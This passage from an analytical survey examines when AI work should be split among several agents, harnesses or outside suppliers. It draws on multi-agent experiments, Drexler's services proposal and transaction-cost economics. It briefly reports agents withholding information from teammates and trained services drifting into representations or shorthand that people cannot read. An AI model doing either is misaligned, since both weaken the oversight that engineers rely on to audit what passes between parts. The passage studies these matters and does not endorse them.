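Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, add free-riding as an explanation. In their setting, every agent benefits from the shared result but is penalized for its own effort, so one may learn to leave most of the work to the other. That agent then does badly with a partner who does less. As a remedy, the researchers train each agent as though its partner might behave worse than usual, within limits.

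In one example from Qu and colleagues, two robots push an object towards a target. Each robot's penalty is half the square of the remaining distance plus half the square of its own push. Suppose the target is 30 units away. If each robot considers only its own penalty, both push 10 and the object stops 10 short, giving each a penalty of 50 + 50 = 100. With moderate caution about the partner, each pushes 12, the object stops 6 short, and the penalty falls to 18 + 72 = 90. With twice as much caution, each pushes 15 and the object reaches the target, but the penalty rises to 112.5, all of it from effort. (These sums leave out random variation in the pushes, which adds the same amount in each case.) Some caution about one's partner can therefore lower the penalty or leave it unchanged, but too much raises it. Qu and colleagues prove this kind of result only for simple games, and they call their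 experiments with language models preliminary.

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports a related result from a control task. Agents trained with partners from the usual methods came to depend on how those partners had been produced. Agents trained with partners that reacted late and inconsistently did not develop this dependence. They did no worse with competent partners, though they were not better overall. This training resembles dropout, since an agent can't rely too heavily on a partner that is often late.

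Some agents trained separately work well together. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from five separate training runs drove about as well with drivers from other runs as with drivers from their own. This may be because roads leave less room for private conventions than an empty warehouse does.

Language is another possible source of shared conventions. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested language models at Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini, an xAI model, scored 14.9 on average, and teams of only OpenAI's o4-mini scored 11.3. Mixed teams scored in between, whereas agents trained from scratch on the game usually do much worse with partners they didn't train with. The simple specificity measure counts Grok 3 Mini's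 lower score in a mixed team as a loss, but having a weaker partner is enough to explain it. The loss would be a sign of poor fit only if the mixed team scored below what the two models' own scores predict. The evidence covers only one pair of models, both now old.

### A model that outgrew its harness

An agent's model also has a partner in its harness, the ordinary program that decides what information the model gets and can guide its next step. In *JoMoHa*, Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026) used one language model to write the harness and another to do household chores in a simulated home. They first trained the two in turn, each with the latest version of the other. The success rate rose from 83.0% to 90.5% after one round, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and finally 31.5%.

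To find out why, they took one harness from the middle of this run and tested it with two versions of the task model.

| Task model | Without the harness | With the harness | Effect of the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 82.5% | 78.5% | −4.0 |
| Later version | 48.0% | 31.0% | −17.0 |

Between the two versions, success fell by 47.5 points with the harness and by 34.5 points without it. The 34.5 points reflect a worse task model. The other 13.0 points are a loss of fit, because the same harness hurt the later version more than the earlier one. Most of the drop therefore didn't come from poor fit at the time of use, though Wu and colleagues suspect that training under a mismatched harness had harmed the model.

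In one task, the agent had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. The harness checked the wrong place in its records for the latest action, so it didn't register that the sponge was clean and kept directing the model to clean it. The later model repeated steps until it ran out of turns, though it finished the task in 14 turns without the harness. The earlier model succeeded with the same faulty harness, which shows that a well-matched partner can hide a defect until someone replaces that partner.

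Wu and colleagues then trained both models from the result of each shared attempt and reached 97.0%. Training the task model alone, with no harness, gave 89.5%, so the partnership added 7.5 points on these chores. The 97.0% was measured with the original partners, so it doesn't show how much the score would drop if someone replaced either model.

### Connections that people cannot read

In the 2019 debate about Drexler's AI services, one participant asked why services couldn't train one another. A language service might supply a translator, a text classifier and a phone keyboard's autocorrect. Each could send its errors back, so that the language service learned to represent text in a way that suited all three. Rohin Shah broadly agreed that this was possible, but he expected the shared representation to become increasingly specialised to those services and less readable to people.

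The stitching results suggest that such a representation might not be completely private, since separately trained networks often hold similar information that a simple adapter can translate. But the adapter translates it into a form for another network, so an engineer who wants to know whether the language service has passed on something confidential still sees only lists of numbers. Hernandez and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that those numbers mean what the engineer expects.

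Training parts separately doesn't make the connections between them readable either. FlexOlmo's experts never train together, and their common standard makes them easy to replace, but what passes between them is as unreadable as in any other network. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the two parts did adapt to each other, but one of them wrote a program, so the researchers could find the line with the mistake. For Drexler's safety case, developers therefore need both replaceable parts and connections in text or code. Even with text connections, agents that train together could drift into a shorthand that people misread.

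### Dependence without bargaining

The parallel with Williamson's theory holds for dependence. The middle layers of Yosinski and colleagues' network were worth more together than apart, like the metalworking shop's tool and the furniture maker's chair. But layers can't bargain, so if one company holds both parts, the loss from separating them is an engineering expense that nobody can exploit.

Hold-up becomes possible when different companies control the parts. In the tax example, the old reader's supplier could raise its price by up to 15,000 for the coming year before the business would do better to switch, assuming the new reader costs what the old one did before the increase. Without the adapter, the cheapest way to switch would be to retrain the calculator, and the limit would rise to 22,000. The business is better protected if it has a copy of the old reader's weights and the right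 to keep using them, because the supplier can then withhold only improvements.

The cost of replacing a part remains even when everyone behaves well. Ghosh and Chakraborty (2026), in *Route, Communicate, and Reason*, measured it in a system that consults several frozen language models and combines their answers. Small trained components decide which models to consult and which contributions to drop, based on lists of numbers derived from each model's output. Swapping in a new model without adjustment cut accuracy on a hard general test from 78.2% to 60.1%, because the new model's numbers had a different scale and the old cut-off points no longer suited them.

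Ghosh and Chakraborty then let the system rescale the new model's numbers using 64 example questions. Accuracy right after the swap was between 69.3% and 78.1%, depending on which model replaced which, and it returned to normal within nine batches of questions. Replacing a model with a close relative did less harm than replacing it with one from another family. They don't say which models they swapped in the test without rescaling, so part of the 18-point fall may be due to an unusually poor match between the two models. The language models also stayed frozen during training while the components around them adapted, which should make replacement easier than in a system where both had adapted.

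A business pays replacement costs every time a part changes, and AI suppliers change their models often. In the tax example, retraining the calculator costs 17,000 more than training an adapter and saves 10,000 a year, so it pays only if the new reader stays in use for more than about 20 months. If the supplier releases a new reader every year, the business should use the adapter each time and accept a few more wrong returns.

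## Experiments comparing one agent with several

A tax business that has chosen a model must also decide how many copies of it should work on each return. One copy can do the whole job, or several can share it, each with its own context and instructions. Researchers call the second arrangement a multi-agent system. Each agent usually has a role, such as planner, calculator or critic, and the agents exchange messages, mostly in ordinary text. A coordinator often hands out the work and combines the results.

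Dividing a task among several copies of one model can help because each copy's context can hold just what its part needs, the copies can work at the same time, and one copy can check another's work. Unlike a joiner who makes only joints, a copy doesn't get better at its role with practice, because its weights are fixed. The business pays for the messages between copies, and for mistakes when a message leaves something out.

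### Many tries against one

Five agents that discuss a question for three rounds call the model 15 times. If researchers compare the team with a single call, the team may do better only because it had more attempts. A fairer comparison is with a vote, in which the model answers the same question many times independently and researchers take the most common answer.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) calculates how many answers that vote should include. Five agents make 15 calls over three rounds. In rounds two and three, each agent also reads the other four agents' latest messages, for a total of 40 messages. If the written answer accounts for a fifth of the tokens in a typical call, reading these messages uses as many tokens as 8 more calls. The team should therefore be compared with a vote over 23 answers, rather than 5 or 15.

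Whether a debate among agents does better can depend on what it is compared with. Across 14 comparisons that Choi and colleagues published in 2025, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote over five separate answers 74.7%. The vote also used less computation than the debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found much the same with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 hard exam questions.

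| Method | Right answers | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 40.8% | 1,172 |
| Debate, five agents, three rounds | 56.7% | 19,571 |
| Vote over 16 separate answers | 58.1% | 13,982 |

The difference between the debate and the vote is within the margin of error, so the experiment doesn't show that debate is worse. But voting without any discussion produced nearly all of the debate's apparent gain of 16 points.

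Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then reviewed nine published studies. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten a single answer and a vote was also available, the team's lead disappeared when it was compared with the vote. Across 474 comparisons with votes or with opponents under a shared resource limit, teams failed to come out ahead 74% of the time and scored 4.2 points lower on average. He chose the nine studies himself, and six were sceptical audits, so these figures are weak evidence of how often teams help in general. They are better evidence that a published gain over one quick answer shouldn't count for much.

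### Dividing a fixed budget

A team with a fixed number of tokens has to divide them among its calls after paying for overhead, such as role instructions and copies of earlier messages. If B is the budget, K the number of agents and T the number of rounds, the tokens left for each call are

(B − total overhead) / (K × T)

Suppose the budget is 12,000 tokens, and three agents work for two rounds. If each agent has 500 tokens of overhead, 10,500 tokens remain, or 1,750 for each of the six calls. A single agent with the same overhead can spend 11,500 tokens on one uninterrupted piece of reasoning.

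Comparing 1,750 tokens with 11,500 overstates the team's disadvantage, because the team as a whole still has 10,500 tokens for thinking, only about 9% fewer than the single agent. Most of the difference per call comes from dividing the work, which does no harm if the job splits into six independent parts. But if each step depends on the one before, every agent after the first has to spend some of its 1,750 tokens reconstructing what the previous one worked out.

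Longer messages increase the overhead. If each agent's second call also has to read a 500-token message from each of the other two agents, reading them takes another 3,000 tokens in total and leaves 1,250 per call.

### Why a message cannot add information

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Suppose one agent has the whole context and another has only a message written from it. The first agent could write the same message and then answer as the second would, so the best possible use of the context is at least as good as the best possible use of the message. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.

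In the tax example, the document reader's table couldn't contain more information about the right deduction than the invoice and the email did, and it contained less.

The proof is sound, but it assumes an ideal reader, and a real model may miss a fact in a long context that it would notice in a short summary. It also assumes that the agent sees only the message. In a debate, every agent normally sees the whole question too, so passing messages loses no information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a companion result, that if all the agents start with the same evidence, their discussion adds no information about the answer. Any benefit must then come from the extra computation, and the proof doesn't show whether discussion or voting uses it better.

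Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on questions that need several facts in succession, such as one asking for the founding date of the university a novelist's father attended. They used Alibaba's Qwen3, two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and a version of Meta's Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. They gave the single agent and the team the same limit on total thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over the four models and two sets of questions.

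| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Agents in sequence | Debate | Agents in different roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 36.5 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 38.1 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 39.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.3 |

At 100 tokens, no system had room to reason usefully. From 500 tokens upwards the single agent led, but with a large budget most of its lead over the debate disappeared. The sequence of agents stayed about four points behind the single agent. It is the closest match to a single agent's reasoning, since both work through the question step by step. The main difference is that agents in the sequence have to pass their intermediate results down the line in messages.

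Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception to the averages on the harder set of questions, where debate beat the plain single agent by 3 to 5 points at every budget from 500 tokens up. Tran and Kiela count systems as tied when their margins of error overlap. The lead shrank when they asked the single agent to consider different readings of the question before answering. At 5,000 tokens, that instruction raised the single agent's score from 41.9% to 45.5%, compared with 47.0% for debate.

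The Gemini models often used far fewer thinking tokens than the caps allowed. On the harder questions with a cap of 1,000 tokens, a single copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about 260 tokens of visible thinking, and the sequence of agents produced about 530. The single agent still got 33.1% of the questions right, compared with 28.7% for the sequence.

Of 1,175 questions, the single agent correctly answered 124 that the sequence got wrong, and the sequence correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The sequence considered about twice as many people, places and other named things, which sometimes turned up an answer the single agent had not considered. More often, it drifted from the question, or found the right answer and then lost it in the final step.

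### When several agents catch up

If a single agent's weakness is that it overlooks things in its context, a team should do relatively better as the context gets harder to use. Tran and Kiela tested this with Qwen3 by replacing some of the input tokens with random ones. The single agent still did better when 30% were replaced, the systems were close at 50%, and the sequence of agents was clearly better at 70%. Blanking out tokens had a similar effect.

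Ordinary office clutter, such as a messy folder of invoices, is very different from a text with 70% of its words scrambled. The test closest to ordinary office work added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, and the single agent stayed ahead throughout, though by less than with clean input. The experiment therefore supports the idea that teams can cope better with a corrupted context, but it is weak evidence that ordinary clutter is enough to justify using a team.

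Agents can also gain from talking if each holds evidence the others lack. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle that psychologists first used on human groups in 1985. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose one of four candidates. All five saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of the six facts that favoured the right one. All the facts together pointed clearly to the right candidate.

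| Arrangement | Right answers | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One copy with all the facts | 92.5% | 777 |
| Vote over 30 answers, each from a partial view | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Five copies with partial views, debating | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| The same, but with messages taken from other questions | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Guessing | 25% | 0 |

Discussion was far better than voting, as theory predicts, but worse than guessing, and the copies did no better with real messages than with irrelevant ones. Every copy mentioned all the facts it held privately in only 12 puzzles (6%), and even in those the copies answered only a third correctly. When a copy and its four partners all favoured the wrong candidate, the copy changed its answer 4% of the time, compared with 63% when the messages were irrelevant.

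A larger model with 14 billion weights that reasons before answering did even worse. It solved all 50 puzzles when it had all the facts, but none in the debate. About 94% of what it wrote was reasoning that its partners never saw.

The puzzle is deliberately hard, and both models are far smaller than the ones companies now sell. An agent using a stronger model might ask its partners what they know. But the separate services in the tax example failed in the same way.

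### Which jobs gained and which lost

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, ran six published team designs and a single agent on the same ten tests, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 throughout. Each system attempted 3,302 tasks three times.

| Test | Single agent | Best of the six teams | Teams ahead of the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 48.9% | 36.7% | 0 |
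| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.2% | 94.0% | 0 |
| Hard exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 86.3% | 85.8% | 0 |
| Advanced mathematics (MATH) | 67.7% | 68.4% | 1 |
| Mixed reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 78.3% | 94.6% | 1 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 90.2% | 94.5% | 3 |
| Questions that need searching (HotpotQA) | 63.1% | 69.8% | 3 |
| Following detailed instructions (IFEval) | 63.1% | 85.3% | 3 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 85.0% | 94.7% | 4 |
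| Short programs (MBPP) | 68.5% | 76.2% | 6 |

Teams did best at writing short programs and worst at mathematics. A likely reason is that a second reader can easily check whether an answer has exactly three paragraphs or whether a function handles an empty list, while a long calculation is hard to check without redoing it. The column for the best team overstates how well teams would do in practice, because nobody would know beforehand which of the six designs to pick. For example, the design that did best at following instructions got only 4.4% on competition mathematics, though that test has just 30 problems.

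Over all ten tests, only one team beat the single agent. EvoAgent, which tries out variations of its agents' instructions, got 79.7% right, against 76.7% for the single agent. The other teams got between 67.9% and 74.9%.

EvoAgent also used about 6,300 more tokens per task than the single agent, or roughly 207,000 extra tokens for each additional right answer. At an assumed price of two dollars per million tokens, that's about 41 cents, which is cheap if a wrong tax return takes an accountant an hour to fix. ChatEval, in which agents in different roles discuss an answer, would be harder to justify because it used 4.3 times as many tokens as the single agent and got fewer answers right. Two other designs, CAMEL and Jarvis, used only about a third of the single agent's tokens but scored 7 to 8 points lower.

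Fu and colleagues gave every system the same limits on steps within a run but didn't equalize total tokens. Their single agent could also delegate web searches to a helper, so in terms of the theory it already used one outside service.

The experiments also used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require searching the web and opening files. With GPT-4.1, Jarvis solved 77, the single agent 62 and EvoAgent 60. With Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, all six teams did worse than the single agent. Each setup was run once, so small gaps mean little. A separate trial ran GPT-4.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, which created agents as it needed them. This setup solved 110 tasks with about an eighth of the single agent's tokens. Claude Code had different software and limits, so the trial can't show whether the extra agents helped. It suggests that the surrounding program can matter more than the choice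 among the six team designs.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 combinations of model, task and team design with matched computation. Teams improved most over a single agent, by 80.8%, on financial reasoning that a coordinator could split into separate analyses. The percentage is relative, so a rise from 30% to about 54% correct would be a gain of this size. Teams did up to 70% worse than one agent on a planning task in which each step changes what is possible next.

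"Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems" found that teams lost efficiency on jobs with many tools, such as office workflows with 16 tools, because dividing the tokens among the agents left each one too few to use the tools properly. Agents that worked independently, with no one checking their results, amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent. A coordinator that reviewed the work reduced this to 4.4 times.

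Kim and colleagues also reported that teams helped little, or did harm, once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. If that holds generally, the case for teams weakens as models improve. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the same pattern in their published results for software and command-line tasks, where teams gained 5.6 points when the single agent scored below 45% and lost 13.9 points when it scored above. But each of those results came from only 20 tasks, and the other studies he examined showed no such change at 45%, so the figure is probably specific to the tasks and models Kim and colleagues used.

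### How a team loses a right answer

Suppose that in each round of discussion, a wrong agent has a 30% chance of switching to the right answer, and a right agent has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one. If 60 of 100 agents start out right, on average 12 switch to the right answer and 6 switch away from it, so 66 are right after one round. If 85 start out right, on average 4.5 switch to the right answer and 8.5 switch away from it, so 81 are right. At these rates, discussion helps only while fewer than 75% of agents are right.

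Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves the general rule that the break-even point is the correction rate divided by the sum of the two rates. The rule unrealistically assumes that the rates stay the same however many agents agree, but it still explains how a discussion that helps a weak model could harm a strong one.

In one ChatEval run on school mathematics, Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the team's final answer on 371 problems. The discussion corrected 6 wrong answers and made 36 right answers wrong. In at least one case, the agents' messages still contained the right answer, but the system lost it while producing the final output.

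Agreement within a team can also mislead a customer. In the exam-question test with Llama, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer 16.4% of the time after debating, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently. A business that used disagreement as a warning would catch fewer mistakes if it let its agents talk first.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Mert Cemri and colleagues, 2025), the best-known catalogue of such failures, uses records of teams at work to sort them into 14 kinds under three headings. Some failures came from the design, such as an agent that ignored its role or didn't know when to stop. Others happened between agents, when one withheld information or disregarded what another had sent. In the rest, the team didn't verify its result or verified it badly.

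Several of these failures resemble those Hodgson described, in which an instruction goes wrong between an honest boss and an honest worker. The catalogue is less useful for judging whether teams are worth using, because a single agent also repeats steps and stops too early. To settle that question, researchers would have to count the same failures in one agent doing the same work.

### Messages as transaction costs

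He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, apply Coase's and Williamson's work on transaction costs to AI agents. They distinguish the tokens agents spend on the work itself from those spent on coordination, such as sending each other context, converting data into an agreed format and resolving conflicts. They call the coordination spending internal transaction costs. As a team grows, each agent's share of the work gets easier, but the number of possible connections between agents grows roughly with the square of the team's size. Total cost is lowest at the size where adding another agent would cost as much in coordination as it saves in work.

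This applies Coase's rule for the size of a firm to agents instead of employees, and it has the same form as Guarraci's formula for dividing a job into units. He and colleagues draw the cost curve from theory and don't fit it to data.

Their definition of a message's cost is more useful. It adds the price of the tokens, the value of the time spent waiting and the cost of making formats match. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 tokens at two dollars per million, and an accountant who earns 60 dollars an hour waits 30 seconds for the agents to synchronize. The tokens cost two cents and the waiting costs 50 cents. Comparisons that count only tokens could therefore miss most of the cost, or most of the benefit when agents work in parallel and finish sooner.

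The survey also reports measurements of token use. In one study of agent teams, agents read two to three tokens for every one they wrote, so most of the cost came from loading context. In ChatDev, a simulated software company made up of agents, repeated code review used 59.4% of the tokens.

It's unclear how much of this is a transaction cost. Williamson's theory would count review as one because it is a form of checking, but review also improves the program, which makes it part of production. Single agents also reread a great deal. In a study of eight models on 500 programming tasks, coding agents read more than 150 tokens for every token they wrote. Finding the cost of dividing the work would require subtracting the tokens a single agent uses to reread its own notes. The survey does not report this calculation.

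The programming study also found that the same task could use up to 30 times as many tokens in one run as in another, and that models predicted their own token use poorly. A company that counts tokens to find Coase's boundary would need many runs to get a reliable answer.

### What companies reported

In June 2025 Anthropic described Claude's research system, in which a lead agent plans a search and sends several subagents to look into different parts of it at the same time. On Anthropic's own research test, Claude Opus 4 leading subagents that ran the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 working alone.

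Anthropic also reported that its agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so the team probably used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. In a separate test of web browsing, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Tran and Kiela cite the report as support for their view that teams do better mostly because they use more tokens. That is a fair reading, but the ability to use more tokens may be the reason to use a team. Each subagent has its own context window, so a team can read far more than fits into one, and a single agent might be unable to use the same number of tokens well.

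Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, argued the opposite in the same month in a post titled *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Its example was a request to build a copy of the phone game Flappy Bird. One subagent builds a background in the style of Super Mario, another builds a bird that doesn't match it, and a third agent must combine them. Giving each subagent the original request doesn't solve this, because each one makes small decisions that nobody wrote down. Cognition recommended a single agent that keeps the whole history in one context, and a second model that compresses the history when it gets too long.

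These reports conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they cover different kinds of work. Anthropic's example is searching for information, where one subagent's findings rarely constrain what another should look for, while Cognition's is writing software, where almost every choice affects the others. Anthropic wrote that most coding has fewer tasks that agents can truly do in parallel than research does. In Baldwin's terms, research has more thin crossing points, where little has to pass between workers. Fu and colleagues' teams did well on short programs, but this doesn't contradict Cognition, since a single function leaves little room for conflicting decisions.

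Neither company published a comparison at equal cost, and both were describing products they sell. Cognition gave an argument and an example but no measurements. Both companies wrote about models that are now several generations old.

### One model and one owner

In nearly all these experiments, the agents are copies of one model and the researcher controls all of them. No agent in these tests has an owner who could raise its price or conceal a fault, and nobody has to negotiate. The tests therefore show what happens when a company divides the context among agents, but not when it buys parts of the work from suppliers.

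Even within one company, using different models might help, because they may make different mistakes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and a Qwen model of similar size. Across 250 questions, their errors overlapped less than those of two copies of the same model, but a mixed vote was 0.3 points more accurate than a vote by one model, well within the margin of error. Both models were weak, and none of the comparisons he collected tested a mixed team against the best single model at equal cost.

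The experiments also mostly used short tasks. Only 62 of the 474 comparisons in his audit involved software work or web browsing, and none of the nine studies controlled how long a customer had to wait. In the week before the filing deadline, an accountant might prefer a team of agents that takes ten minutes to a single agent that costs half as much and takes an hour.

The candidate puzzle comes closest to testing how much Drexler's safety proposal would reduce performance, because he wanted to limit what each service can see. Accuracy fell from 92.5% to 18.2% when the facts were divided. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tried 80 small programming tasks in which each of three agents knew only one of the three requirements, and ordinary software tested every finished program. The divided team's programs passed about 9 percentage points less often than those from a single agent that knew all three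 requirements, with a margin of error that included no difference. The tasks in the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but hiding information from agents probably lowers performance less when a reliable test can reject bad work.

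## Whether AI agents make markets cheaper to use

A company that buys from strangers has to find them, agree on a price and settle who would pay for a mistake, none of which the agents in those experiments had to do. Some economists expect AI to make these tasks much cheaper.

### What an agent could do for a buyer

In the 2025 book chapter *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues make the fullest case that AI agents could make markets cheaper to use. They argue that agents could do the work behind transaction costs very cheaply, from learning prices to monitoring the other party. Companies would then have reason to reconsider what they make themselves and what they buy.

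Suppose the furniture maker suspects that one of ten other tax services would save it 200 a year. Its accountant costs 60 an hour and would need half an hour to question each service, so the search would cost 300 and the company stays with its current supplier. If an agent can collect all ten quotes for a total of 5, the search is worthwhile, and the current supplier can no longer rely on customers staying because it costs too much to compare alternatives.

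Agents might also bargain differently from people. People want to finish a negotiation because their time is scarce, but an agent is limited mainly by the cost of computing, so it can start early and negotiate with many sellers at once. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in summer 2027.

AI agents should lower the cost of using markets more when buyers can easily describe what they want. A home seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a home buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other things, and can't list them all. Similarly, agents should lower the cost of buying standard screws more than that of buying a custom metal joint. But companies already buy their screws, so this saving would change few decisions about whether to make or buy.

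The chapter is an argument about what could happen, and Shahidi and colleagues call the net effect an empirical question. The field studies they cite each cover a single step in hiring. In one, software that helped people write job applications raised their chances of being hired. None of the studies shows a company buying something it used to make.

### Crowded markets and hidden prices

AI agents can crowd a market with requests because each one takes so little effort to send. Suppose 100 companies each need one supplier and 100 suppliers compete for the work. If every company asks three suppliers for a quote, the average supplier answers three requests for each job it wins. If every company's agent asks all 100 suppliers, that rises to 100 requests per job, and a request no longer shows serious interest. Employers already have this problem with job applications that AI helped to write.

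Suppliers can discourage pointless requests from AI agents by charging for them. Cloudflare, which manages internet traffic for websites, has introduced a feature that lets site owners charge agents for reading their pages. But these fees restore part of the cost that agents were supposed to remove.

Shahidi and colleagues also expect sellers to make prices harder to compare. Many economists predicted that the internet would nearly eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely failed to. A tax service can advertise a low price and charge separately for each form, and if agents account for those fees, it can try more complicated pricing. Easier search can even raise prices when products differ, because a buyer who finds exactly the right product has less reason to accept a substitute.

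How much a buyer saves also depends on who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that customers bring themselves from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a marketplace provides to its visitors. The marketplace's agent has better information about the site but may steer customers toward whatever earns the marketplace more. A marketplace might also shut out agents that customers bring.

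David Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft Research, develops this point in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, his comment on the chapter. He expects today's agents, which click through websites as a person would, to give way to customers' agents that deal directly with businesses' agents. The cost of communication between buyers and sellers could then fall almost to zero. But large platforms profit when it is hard to deal with anyone outside the platform, and they can keep it hard by limiting which agents may talk to each other. Better technology wouldn't remove the transaction costs that result from these business decisions.

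### One link for every pair, or one link each

*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) turned the optimistic argument into a model. A "headless" firm separates the part that customers deal with from the parts that do the work. The model is shaped like an hourglass, with a personalised interface at the top, many specialised agents at the bottom, and a thin shared protocol (a common set of rules for exchanging messages) between them.

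Connecting every pair of n components directly takes n(n − 1)/2 custom links, while connecting each component once to a shared protocol takes n.

| Components | Links if every pair is connected | Links through one protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 |

Adding one more component to the existing 100 takes 100 new links if every pair is connected directly, but only one if all the components use a shared protocol. Klein and Wieczorek say that companies could test this by recording how many hours their engineers spend connecting each new supplier. If the hours per supplier stay roughly constant as the number of suppliers grows, the protocol is working as they predict.

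The table exaggerates the difference, because few systems need a link between every pair of components. The furniture maker's document reader, for example, doesn't need to exchange data with its delivery software. A connection that has to work for everybody may also cost more than a private one. If it costs three times as much, the protocol saves money only with more than seven components, even when every pair needs a link.

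The protocol also doesn't check anybody's work. Klein and Wieczorek give the cost of checking one job as

b × k^γ + d × q × k²

where k is the number of suppliers that work on the job, and b and d are unit costs. The first term covers checks on each supplier separately. If suppliers can share the same tests, γ is below 1 and this term grows slowly. The second covers checks that suppliers' results agree with one another, and q is the share of suppliers whose results must agree.

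If b and d are 1 and γ is one half, checking costs 2 for a job with 4 suppliers and 4 for a job with 16 when no results have to agree. When a quarter of the suppliers must agree, it costs 6 with 4 suppliers and 68 with 16. The formula overstates the cost with 16 suppliers because it counts 64 comparisons, while the four suppliers that must agree form only six pairs. Klein and Wieczorek call it a worst case. Still, it explains why the tax return was hard to divide, because the invoice, the email, the tax rule and the calculation all had to agree about one date.

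With a shared protocol, coordination cost grows with the amount of work done rather than the number of connections, but only if few results from different suppliers have to agree with each other. Klein and Wieczorek expect their hourglass design to suit research, analysis and drafting, but to fail for bank settlement and safety-critical control.

They also expect concentration to return if one company gains control of the middle layer. A company that decides who may connect, which supplier gets each job and whose reputation counts can charge for access. An interface that changes with every task may also confuse users so much that coordination costs rise again.

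Liability is another source of concentration. In the model, the cost of delegating a job is the cost of computing plus the expected cost of a mistake. If computing costs 0.10 and there is a 1% chance of an error costing 5,000, the job costs 50.10, and free computing would save only 0.10. Customers will therefore pay companies to take responsibility for results. Klein and Wieczorek write that if the company that controls the middle layer also takes on the liability, it is in effect a large integrated firm again.

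Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds products of this kind, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested the model. They assume that γ is below 1. As evidence that protocols make connections easy, they say that connecting a new tool often takes about the same small effort each time, and they cite only Anthropic's description of its own protocol.

### What a protocol settles

The Model Context Protocol standardises how an agent learns what a tool does, calls it and receives the result. Google's Agent2Agent protocol is meant for exchanges between agents. With such standards, a supplier can describe its service once, and engineers don't have to write a new connection for every customer.

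Most of the transaction costs that Coase and Williamson described remain. The customer and supplier still have to agree on the price, what the supplier may do with the customer's data, how good the work must be and who pays if it is wrong. They also have to agree on what their terms mean. Klein and Wieczorek describe how companies that divided their software into services found that two services could use the same field name with different meanings. For example, the furniture maker's document reader and calculator could both have a field called "date", which is the invoice date in one and the date the saw entered service in the other.

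Klein and Wieczorek expect language models to reconcile such differences. Models are probably good at converting one format into another, but they can't convert a date that the other side never sent.

### Specialist products that come apart unevenly

In May 2026, Hydari and Muzaffar published two papers on companies that sell AI products for one field, such as accounting, law or healthcare. *Going Headless?* starts from the customer's choice between buying a finished product and assembling one from parts. Customers mostly bought the finished product because connecting the parts and handling errors between them cost more than the seller's markup. A general agent can now do much of the connecting, so customers will pay less for whatever it can assemble easily and keep paying for the rest.

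In a hypothetical example, a tax product costs 100, of which 55 pays for reading documents and calculating, and 45 for the review and records behind the accountant's signature. Other suppliers charge 45 for the reading and calculating, but connecting them used to cost another 40. An agent connects them for 5, bringing the total to 50, so the customer stops buying that part of the product. Another supplier would do the review for 40, but tracing where the figures came from would cost another 30 in staff work. The agent hardly reduces that cost, so the customer keeps buying the review from the original supplier.

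Founders and investors have been urging specialist companies to "go headless", meaning to give up their own user interfaces and let general agents call their expertise as a service. Hydari and Muzaffar think this is right for companies that extract data or classify documents, because customers can easily check the output. They think it could ruin a company whose customers pay for a judgment that somebody has to defend. If the work happens inside the general agent, the evidence and approvals may accumulate there too, and the specialist may not notice what it has given away. Many companies sell both kinds of service. For example, a legal AI company can sell citation checking separately and keep control of the process that leads to a filed brief.

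*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) gives two conditions for a separate service: the customer can check the result cheaply, and responsibility for it can pass to someone else.

| | Responsibility can move | Responsibility can't move |
|---|---|---|
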